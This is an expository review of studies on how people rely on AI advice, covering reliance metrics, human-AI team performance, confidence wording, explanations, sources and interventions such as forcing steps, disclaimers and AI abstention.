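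This person has some ability to spot mistakes, because they overrode a quarter of the AI's wrong answers and only an eighth of its right ones. But on a two-option question, overriding a wrong answer gains a point and overriding a right one loses a point, so overriding raises the score only if more than half of the overridden answers are wrong. Here, only 5 of 15 were, so overriding lowered this person's score. To raise their score by overriding, a person has to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one when the AI is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely when it is right 95% of the time.

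### Why the first answer matters

In the example, the over-reliance rate is 75% (15 of the AI's 20 wrong answers) and the under-reliance rate is 12.5% (10 of its 80 right ones). A researcher can calculate both from final answers alone, but the rates do not show what the person would have answered without the AI.

Suppose the researcher had also asked for an answer before showing the AI's.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Questions | Final answers correct |
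|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The person would have scored 60 alone, so the AI helped them. Of the 15 wrong answers counted as following the AI, 10 were mistakes the person had already made. Leaving those 10 questions out lowers the over-reliance rate from 75% to 50%, because the person gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one on only 5 of the 10 questions that remain.

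Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two ratios on the first answer:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

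In the example, AI reliance is 20/30, or 67%, and self-reliance is 5/10, or 50%. Neither rate means much alone, because a person can score 100% on one without distinguishing good advice from bad. A person who always switches scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and a person who never switches scores the reverse. A better test is whether people switch more often to right advice than to wrong advice. The person in the example did, switching 67% of the time when the advice was right and 50% of the time when it was wrong.

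An experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows that self-reliance can be misleading when read without AI reliance. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, showed them an AI's verdict, and let them judge again. The AI was normally right about 86% of reviews, but the researchers picked ones on which it was right only half the time. Participants who saw only the verdict had a self-reliance of 71.9%, meaning they switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the participants' AI reliance was 29.6%, meaning they switched to right advice almost as rarely. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI's verdict was, and there is almost no sign that they could tell when it was wrong.

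Other participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI. They switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, so they were somewhat selective. The increase in switching to right advice was only just statistically significant, and their final accuracy of 56% was not clearly better than their accuracy without the AI.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples as an explanation had higher AI reliance than people who saw which features had influenced the AI, but lower self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Reporting only one of these ratios could have made the examples look like either a success or a failure.

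The ratios leave out every question on which the person and the AI first gave the same answer. That makes sense for measuring the effect of advice, but 10 of the 25 wrong final answers in the example were mistakes that the person and the AI shared. The ratios can also be based on very few cases. In the hotel experiment, people were right a little over half the time at first and the AI was right exactly half the time, so each of a person's ratios depended on about four reviews. Both ratios also require every answer to be classed as right or wrong, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a chatbot's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion.

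Researchers have not agreed on names for these outcomes either. Raees and Papangelis found that when a person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, this is called "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance", depending on the classification scheme.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Judging reliance by results can be unfair. If an AI is right 99% of the time and gives no sign of when it is wrong, a person who follows it every time is acting sensibly, but will have an over-reliance rate of 100% because they follow every wrong answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two answers and picks whichever is more likely to be right.

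They measure reliance only where the person's first answer and the AI's differ. In the example, the two differ on 40 questions, and the AI is right on 30 of them. The person sided with the AI 25 times, or 62.5%. An ideal decision-maker who always knew which answer to believe would side with it 30 times, or 75%, and score 90. By this measure the person relied on the AI too little, even though they followed it 85% of the time overall, more often than it was right.

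The framework then splits the person's loss into two parts:

reliance loss = (ideal score − best score possible at the person's own rate of siding with the AI) / room for improvement

discrimination loss = (best score possible at that rate − actual score) / room for improvement

The room for improvement is the ideal score minus the score of the AI alone or the person alone, whichever is higher. Here it is 90 − 80, or 10 points. Someone who sided with the AI only 25 times, but on the right 25 questions, would score 85. So the person lost 5 points by siding with the AI too seldom and 10 by siding with it on the wrong questions. Dividing each by the 10 points of room for improvement gives a reliance loss of 0.5 and a discrimination loss of 1.

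Nobody could always know which answer to believe, so the result depends on what clues the ideal decision-maker has. Suppose 10 of the 40 disagreements are about sport, where the person is right 7 times, and the AI is right on 27 of the other 30. If the subject is the only clue, the best rule is to trust oneself on sport and the AI on everything else, which scores 84. Someone who sided with the AI only 25 times could expect at most 80. The person's loss falls from 15 points to 9, of which 4 come from siding with the AI too rarely and 5 from choosing the wrong questions on which to side with it.

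Guo and colleagues mostly used the version with perfect hindsight, which makes the ideal score as high as possible and so tends to exaggerate the loss. They repeated the analysis with coarser clues and reached the same conclusions.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers had not improved people's scores, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did side with the AI more than they should have, but that this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from siding with it on the wrong questions, so persuading everyone to trust the AI a bit less would have helped little.

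Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's may change how they use it. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's relied on the AI at closer to the ideal rate than those who saw its prediction from the start, but they were slightly worse at telling which cases to trust it on. A study that collects first answers may therefore make reliance look better than it is among people who see the AI's answer immediately.

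The framework also treats the final decision as a choice between two answers, so it does not fit a price estimate that someone can move partway towards the AI's. It cannot distinguish a person who misjudges the AI from one who misjudges themselves. For example, a nurse who overrides correct advice about a mole may be underestimating the software or overestimating their own judgment.

### Confident wording and long answers

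To follow an AI selectively, people need some sign of when it is right, and with a chatbot they often have only the text of the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from that text. They showed 122 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

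The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60 with the three models tested, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about likely mistakes that was missing from the models' explanations.

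People also overestimated the models' accuracy, at least on the multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to easier questions might reasonably have expected more. That could explain some of the overestimate, but not why people were so poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

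In a second set of experiments, 179 people saw answers that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right, but their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Each question had four options, so a person who correctly doubted the model's answer still had to choose among three others, and most participants did not know the subject. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants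 agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Confident wording is a useful sign that an answer is right only if AI models use it mostly when they are right. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer exam questions in five languages and say how sure they were. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, and the accuracy of each of the two Llama models was about the same however certain it sounded.

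The researchers also gave hard geography questions to bilingual people, 45 for each language paired with English. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

| Language | People relying on a confident opening | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Llama-3.1-8B's confident answers that were wrong |
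|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 38% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 63% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 77% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 70% |

Rathi and colleagues multiplied the two kinds of figure to estimate how often people would rely on a confident answer that was wrong. The estimate for GPT-4o was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These estimates are rough, because the people and the models answered different questions, and people who see a whole answer may notice that it is implausible. They also cover only confidently worded answers, and GPT-4o hedged most of its answers in Japanese, so they don't show that Japanese speakers would accept more wrong answers overall.

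But the hedging protected Japanese speakers less than one might expect, because they were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Perhaps Japanese speakers hedge so often that they learn little from a "maybe". With English speakers, models seldom mention their confidence unless asked, and earlier work cited by Rathi and colleagues found that people rely on a plain statement even more than on one that sounds certain.

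All of these models are now old. Newer ones may express doubt more accurately, but a user cannot assume so without comparing how often a model is right when it sounds sure and when it does not.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Some participants took the amount of explanation as a reason to believe the answer, although reading an AI's reasons ought to help people find its mistakes. Participants also looked for sources they could check, and they became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

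The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult questions with help from an invented AI called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

| Feature of the AI's reply | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Increased | Increased |
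| Links to sources | Increased, but less than with an explanation | Decreased |
| Explanation that contradicted itself | Not tested | Decreased |

Only the sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. A source gives people something outside the AI's reply to compare it with, whereas an explanation of a wrong answer can be as fluent as an explanation of a right one. Both explanations and sources made people less likely to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed an error, but people could still click on the sources.

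The evidence on contradictions is weaker. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one, and these arose naturally rather than being randomly assigned, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Contradictions can also help people spot only some wrong answers, because the other nine explanations were consistent.

A study can report that explanations improve reliance on an AI even if they do not help people detect its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions, in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow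 the AI, with no sign that the effect depended on whether it was right. If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people follow it more often whether or not it is right will raise the share of appropriate decisions.

People who trust an AI more may also pay more attention to its explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants with higher trust scores used the explanations slightly more to make decisions (a correlation of .26).

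### Doubting, checking and relying

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. A customer who relies on such an answer may not have doubted it, may have doubted it but not checked, or may have checked and missed the error. A record of what the customer did does not show which of these happened.

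Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, use this distinction to review research on hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements by an AI. They focus mainly on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as a bank or a hospital, but they found little research on real ones, so they drew mostly on related experiments. Of the 18 studies in their table, nearly all examined whether people relied on the AI's answer, six whether they checked it, and two whether they doubted it.

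This gap makes it hard to say why people fail to be selective. People who never suspect an error need a better warning sign, but a warning sign will not help those who suspect one and have no time to look it up. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that sources work relatively well because they make checking easier. That explanation fits Kim's results, but few of the studies recorded enough about checking to confirm it.

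People also need to doubt the answers that are wrong, not just AI in general. In one experiment in the review, people became more sceptical of AI overall, but particular false claims influenced them as much as before. Users might do better by learning which kinds of answer are most often wrong, such as citations or the details of a refund policy. None of the studies in the review compared how people treat different kinds of content, so nobody has shown that people already do this.

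Satisfaction is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose cars using either an ordinary search engine or one based on a language model. People preferred the experience with the language model even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

### Misjudging one's own score

People who cannot tell which of an AI's answers are wrong will also have trouble judging their own work when they use it. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues. In the first, 246 Americans answered 20 law school admission questions and had to consult ChatGPT on each one. On average, they thought they had answered about 17 correctly, but the actual average was about 13.

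Fernandes and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. People were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence gave them little guidance about which answers to check. Their overestimate of the total would not have shown this by itself, since someone could be too confident about every answer but less so about the wrong ones.

Participants who knew more about the technology were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. Good and poor performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts, whereas the weakest performers usually overestimate the most when people work without AI. In the second study, with 452 people, the researchers offered a bonus for an accurate estimate, but the people using AI still overestimated their scores, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause.

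ChatGPT improved people's scores. In the first study, people using it got about three more questions right than an earlier group who worked without it, although comparing groups tested at different times is less reliable than assigning people at random. But ChatGPT alone scored higher than people using it. Most participants pasted in the question and accepted the reply. Dolan reports that some lowered their score by overriding good advice or accepting bad advice. Accepting bad advice cannot explain why people scored below ChatGPT, because ChatGPT loses those points too. They must have overridden right answers, or received worse answers to their own prompts than the researchers got when testing ChatGPT alone.

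### When a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

If people could reliably tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, a person with an AI would usually outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared all three in a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

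The person in the opening example showed the same pattern, scoring 60 alone and 75 with an AI that scores 80 on its own. A company that tested only whether its staff improved with the AI would count this as a success and miss that the AI scores higher alone.

When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Both patterns appeared in one experiment in the meta-analysis that used the same screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy throughout.

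| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. Averaging cannot explain the 90% result on the birds, because the average of 81% and 73% is only 77%. If people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, someone who always knew which to believe would score about 95% on the birds and 88% on the hotel reviews. The possible gain over the better of the two is therefore about the same on both tasks, yet people achieved most of it on the birds and none of it on the reviews.

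However, much of the room for improvement on the reviews was probably never usable. People scored 55% on a task with two options, which is close to guessing, and they couldn't know which of their guesses were right. The poor result may be due more to how little they knew about fake reviews than to how people treat AI. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about another hotel review experiment, in which the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting both.

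When people chose among fixed options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27 standard deviations. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19 standard deviations, but this gain rests on only 34 effects and could be due to chance. A person creating something can often use part of the AI's output and rewrite the rest, whereas on a multiple-choice question they can only accept or reject the AI's answer. Explanations and statements of the AI's confidence made no clear difference to whether the combination beat the better of the two.

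Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using AI agents to find the studies and extract their results. By October 2026, it covered 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Without the experiments with extreme results, the shortfall was 0.20.

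So better AI has not removed the shortfall. Whether the shortfall has grown is unclear, because the two estimates have overlapping confidence intervals and come from different tasks. The newer estimate also rests on far less evidence than 451 experiments, because only 54 of them measured how the AI performed alone. Without that measurement, it is impossible to tell whether people would have done better to leave the task to the AI.

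Both analyses also hold the combination of person and AI to a slightly higher standard than they should. They compare it with whichever of the two scored higher alone in the same experiment. When the two are close, luck helps decide which scores higher, and this raises the standard a little above the true ability of either. The problem matters least where the AI was far ahead of people, and in the 2024 analysis the combination clearly fell short of the standard whenever the AI was ahead on average.

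In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. This fits the experiments in which explanations made people follow the AI more. When the AI is more accurate than the person, following it more often raises the person's score even if they never detect its mistakes. Combinations of a person and an AI also did better when each handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

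Human and AI answers can be combined without a person choosing between them. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Pooling diagnoses from doctors and AI models gave more accurate results than using either group alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes that partly cancelled out. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, however, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision, so differences between the person's mistakes and the AI's could help only if the person recognised which answer was right.

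## What brings reliance closer to reliability

When people rely on an AI too much, too little or in the wrong cases, an organisation can change the software's interface, its instructions or the order of the work. Whether the change helps depends on what was wrong. Getting people to rely on an AI more brings reliance closer to reliability only if they were relying on it too little, and getting them to rely on it less may make them miss good advice.

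Suppose a clinic's software is right on 900 of 1,000 photographs of moles, and nurses follow 95% of its right results and 80% of its wrong ones. A warning on the screen lowers these figures to 91% and 60%. The nurses now override 20 more wrong results and 36 more right ones, so they make 16 more mistakes. Mistakes rise even though over-reliance fell by 20 percentage points and the use of right results by only 4, because there are nine times as many right results as wrong ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if the 20 included several cancers the software had missed and the 36 were all harmless moles that a doctor now has to check. The clinic can't work this out unless it counts the effects on right and wrong results separately.

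### Letting people adjust a forecast

People who reject an accurate model may accept it if they can change its answers a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in four experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In Study 1, 288 people predicted the mathematics test percentiles of 20 real high school students from nine facts about each student. They knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts. Others could choose the model and move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or replace up to 10 of the 20 forecasts.

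| Study and task | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose it when they could move each forecast slightly | Chose it when they could replace 10 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, test scores | 32% | 76% (by up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| 2, airline passengers | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| 3, test scores | 47% | 71%, 71% and 68% (by up to 10, 5 and 2 percentiles) | Not tested |

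Very little control was enough to get people to use the model. About as many chose it when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10, although a 2-percentile change barely helps when the model misses by 17.5. People also did not use all the control they had. On average, their forecasts ended up 1.3 percentiles from the model's when the limit was 2, and 5 percentiles away when it was 10.

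People's changes often made the model's forecasts worse, but the changed forecasts were still more accurate than those people made without the model. In Study 4, participants made ten forecasts and then chose a method for ten more. Those who moved the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as those who left the model alone (18.2). The error was 20.3 for people who changed its forecasts without limit and 24.5 for people who worked without it. These differences may partly reflect better forecasters preferring certain methods, but the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes did better.

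Limiting the number of changes worked less well than limiting their size. In Study 2, people who could replace ten of the model's forecasts chose the model far more often than people who could not change any, but they were no more accurate overall.

Experience with an adjustable model also made people more willing to use it without adjustments. For the second round of Study 4, 30% of those who had been free to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had had to use its forecasts as given. People who could adjust the model also stayed about as satisfied with their method after learning how large their errors were. This steady satisfaction is useful if the model is good, but it could also keep people content with a bad one.

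A tight limit on how much people can change a model's output suits people who know nothing that the model doesn't. Dietvorst and colleagues describe research on supply chain companies in which experts reduced error when they made large changes to forecasts but not when they made small ones. A limit on size would have blocked the useful changes and allowed the useless ones. Similarly, a nurse who can see that a supposed mole is a spot of ink needs to be able to overrule the software completely.

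### Showing how a model works

An alternative to giving people control is to show them how the model reaches its answers. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. In the study, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day, with help from a model that was off by about 80 bikes on average. About half of them saw graphs of how each fact affected the model's predictions.

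Of the people who had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% chose it with the graphs and 60.2% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting people adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes had a much larger effect, raising the share from 51.1% to 73.9%. This limited control also reduced average error from 128 bikes to 110. People who could use the model's predictions however they liked had an average error of 100. The model's own average error was 80, lower than that of all three groups.

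People who saw the graphs had slightly smaller errors (109 bikes against 116), but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that the study would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. Transparency may help a little. The graphs showed only the model's general logic, and people saw them before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model. An explanation of a single prediction might do more if it exposes errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

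*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. On average, the interventions reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations, which means that a random person who received one would be more favourable to the algorithm than a random person who did not about 56% of the time. Changes to the setting in which people meet the algorithm worked best. They reduced aversion by 0.55 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 65%. The approaches that Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising include describing the task as more objective and telling people how many others found the algorithm useful.

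These studies measure success by how much aversion falls, not by how well people's reliance matches the algorithm's reliability. A message about satisfied users could promote a bad algorithm as effectively as a good one, because popularity is a poor guide to accuracy. It also doesn't help people spot when a good algorithm is wrong.

### Stating how accurate the AI is

A model's accuracy is at least relevant to how much people should rely on it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) had 1,994 people predict whether participants in 40 speed dates would want to see their date again. People answered, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. The instructions gave the model's accuracy as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or left it out. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was 80%.

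Before seeing these scores, people followed the model more when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was lower or not given. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction before they saw the scores, and about 1.4% afterward.

All four stated accuracy figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that scored between 60% and 95% on 500 other people but made identical predictions for these 40 dates. A company can therefore quote an accuracy figure that is correct for its test cases but badly wrong for the customer's own, and the customer will still act on it.

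A track record can correct a model's stated accuracy, whether that figure is too high or too low. In another experiment by Yin and colleagues, 1,042 people saw a model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. The better its record, the more they followed it on the next 20, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. But 20 cases are too few to measure accuracy precisely, since a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that people relied heavily on a record this short even when they had other information about the model.

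An overall accuracy figure can correct people's level of trust in a model, but it can't help them decide which predictions to doubt because it is the same for every case. A confidence score for each prediction might help with this. Rechkemmer and Yin found that higher scores made people believe more strongly that the model was right, but did not reliably make them follow it. However, they compared models that were generally confident with models that were generally unsure, which is a poor test of whether people notice differences between predictions. In work they cite by Zhang and colleagues, people did trust a model more on the cases where its confidence was higher.

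*Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people's reliance on the AI matched its accuracy better when they were shown how certain it was. Having the AI ask them questions also helped, but a chart of performance did not. Before relying on displayed certainty, as with confident wording, a buyer should check that the AI is right more often when it is more certain.

### Making people think first

People may accept bad advice because they never examine it. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this habit, such as a checklist or a required pause. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

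*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

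| Result | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps clearly reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the figures, people with a forcing step did somewhat worse when the AI was right, picking the right ingredient about 67% of the time instead of 72%. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people who had no AI.

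The steps also reduced goodwill, as participants found these versions more complex. The people who liked and trusted the AI most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings could pick the one that protects users least from the AI's mistakes. The benefit was uneven. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and the best substitute right rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

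Later evidence is mixed. Raees and Papangelis list forcing steps and second opinions among the few interventions that improved appropriate reliance, and report that several others had no effect or a harmful one. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce the AI's influence on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Answering first also did not help people choose when to rely on the AI in the rearrest predictions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

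Forcing steps therefore make the most sense where following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one. A pharmacist could reasonably pause before accepting an unusual dose, but the same pause before every spelling correction would waste time.

### Warnings and hints from chatbots

A chatbot can add a warning to its answer, mark the doubtful parts or leave the user to work out the conclusion. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared these three approaches with an ordinary answer. The 400 participants answered two difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answers, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

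One group saw a standard disclaimer asking them to verify the information. Another saw highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability. A third read an argument for an answer, or most of a calculation, without the final answer. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the law school questions when it differed from their own.

| Form of the advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
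|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often. All three interventions reduced reliance on wrong advice, but only the disclaimer clearly improved the ratio. This result is fragile because the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number. It also did not extend to the bean task, where no intervention improved the ratio. Final scores did not differ clearly between the groups on either task.

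The ratio can be misleading because it ignores how often the AI is right. Highlighting raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.35. But if the AI were right in 80 of every 100 disagreements and people reacted as they did here, highlighting would make them reject about 11 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. The fall in switching to right advice could be due to chance, but a buyer would want to rule out a real fall before turning the feature on.

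Leaving out the final answer made people work harder, and many gave up on the advice. On the bean task, the share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Relative to the time they took over their first answer, these people spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw the ordinary version. The disclaimer added little time, but Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, and each participant in their experiment saw it only four times.

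One approach is for a chatbot to express doubt only when it has reason to. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depended on the wording. Links to sources have the best record with chatbots so far, but users have to be willing and able to check them. Kim and colleagues found that links helped with both right and wrong answers.

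### Letting the AI decline to answer

An AI can also decline to give advice when it is unsure. If it would be right on 80 of 100 questions but declines 20 on which it would be right only half the time, it is right on 70 of the 80 it answers, or 87.5%. The user then has to answer the other 20 alone, and gains only if they get more than 10 right.

When an AI declines to advise on some decisions, people may also treat the advice it does give differently. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. One group received advice on all eight. The other received none on two of the first six, and was told the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful. The researchers actually chose those two at random, to separate the effect of silence from that of better advice.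 They measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The increase among self-rated experts was statistically significant relative to the change in the other group, whose decrease could be due to chance. Withholding advice some of the time seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than persuaded more people. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance began at around 60% in both groups. It later fell to 41% with constant advice, but was 67% with an AI that sometimes declined to give advice.

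Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort explains only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased, so most of the increase must have some other cause.

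The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether these experts would also have accepted more bad advice. Every decision had two equally good options. When someone had already picked one, the AI recommended the other, so switching didn't improve the decision. Acceptance seemed to rise more where the person's first answer was wrong, and experts' final answers became more accurate relative to the other group's, but the researchers treat both findings as exploratory.

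### Matching the remedy to the misfit

The same intervention can help one user and harm another. *Adjust for Trust* proposes that an AI assistant adapt to the user's current level of trust. When trust is low, for example, the assistant could offer an explanation to encourage the user to consider its advice more carefully. This makes sense if the assistant can measure trust well enough. A team that can't measure it could at least avoid giving the same warning to a nurse who rejects nearly all of the AI's advice and one who accepts nearly all of it.

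Before adopting a change, a clinic should test it on cases with known answers, including enough AI mistakes to measure how staff respond to them, and compare the results with those of staff using the old version. The test cases will probably contain a higher share of mistakes than ordinary work does, so the clinic should weight the effects for right and wrong AI results by how often each occurs in ordinary work. It should repeat the test after a few months, because most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and staff may stop noticing a message they see every day.

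| Diagnosis | What has worked | Cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust is too low: people reject an AI that does better than they do | Letting people make small adjustments; giving accuracy figures from similar cases; for self-rated experts, an AI that sometimes declines | Adjustments can add error, and good accuracy figures take many cases to collect | The change would increase use of a poor AI too, or a limit on adjustments blocks a correction that an expert needs to make |
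| Trust is too high: people follow an AI that is often wrong | Showing its poor record on similar cases; making people decide, wait or click before they see its advice | Time, complaints and some lost good advice | Over-reliance falls but overall accuracy does not improve |
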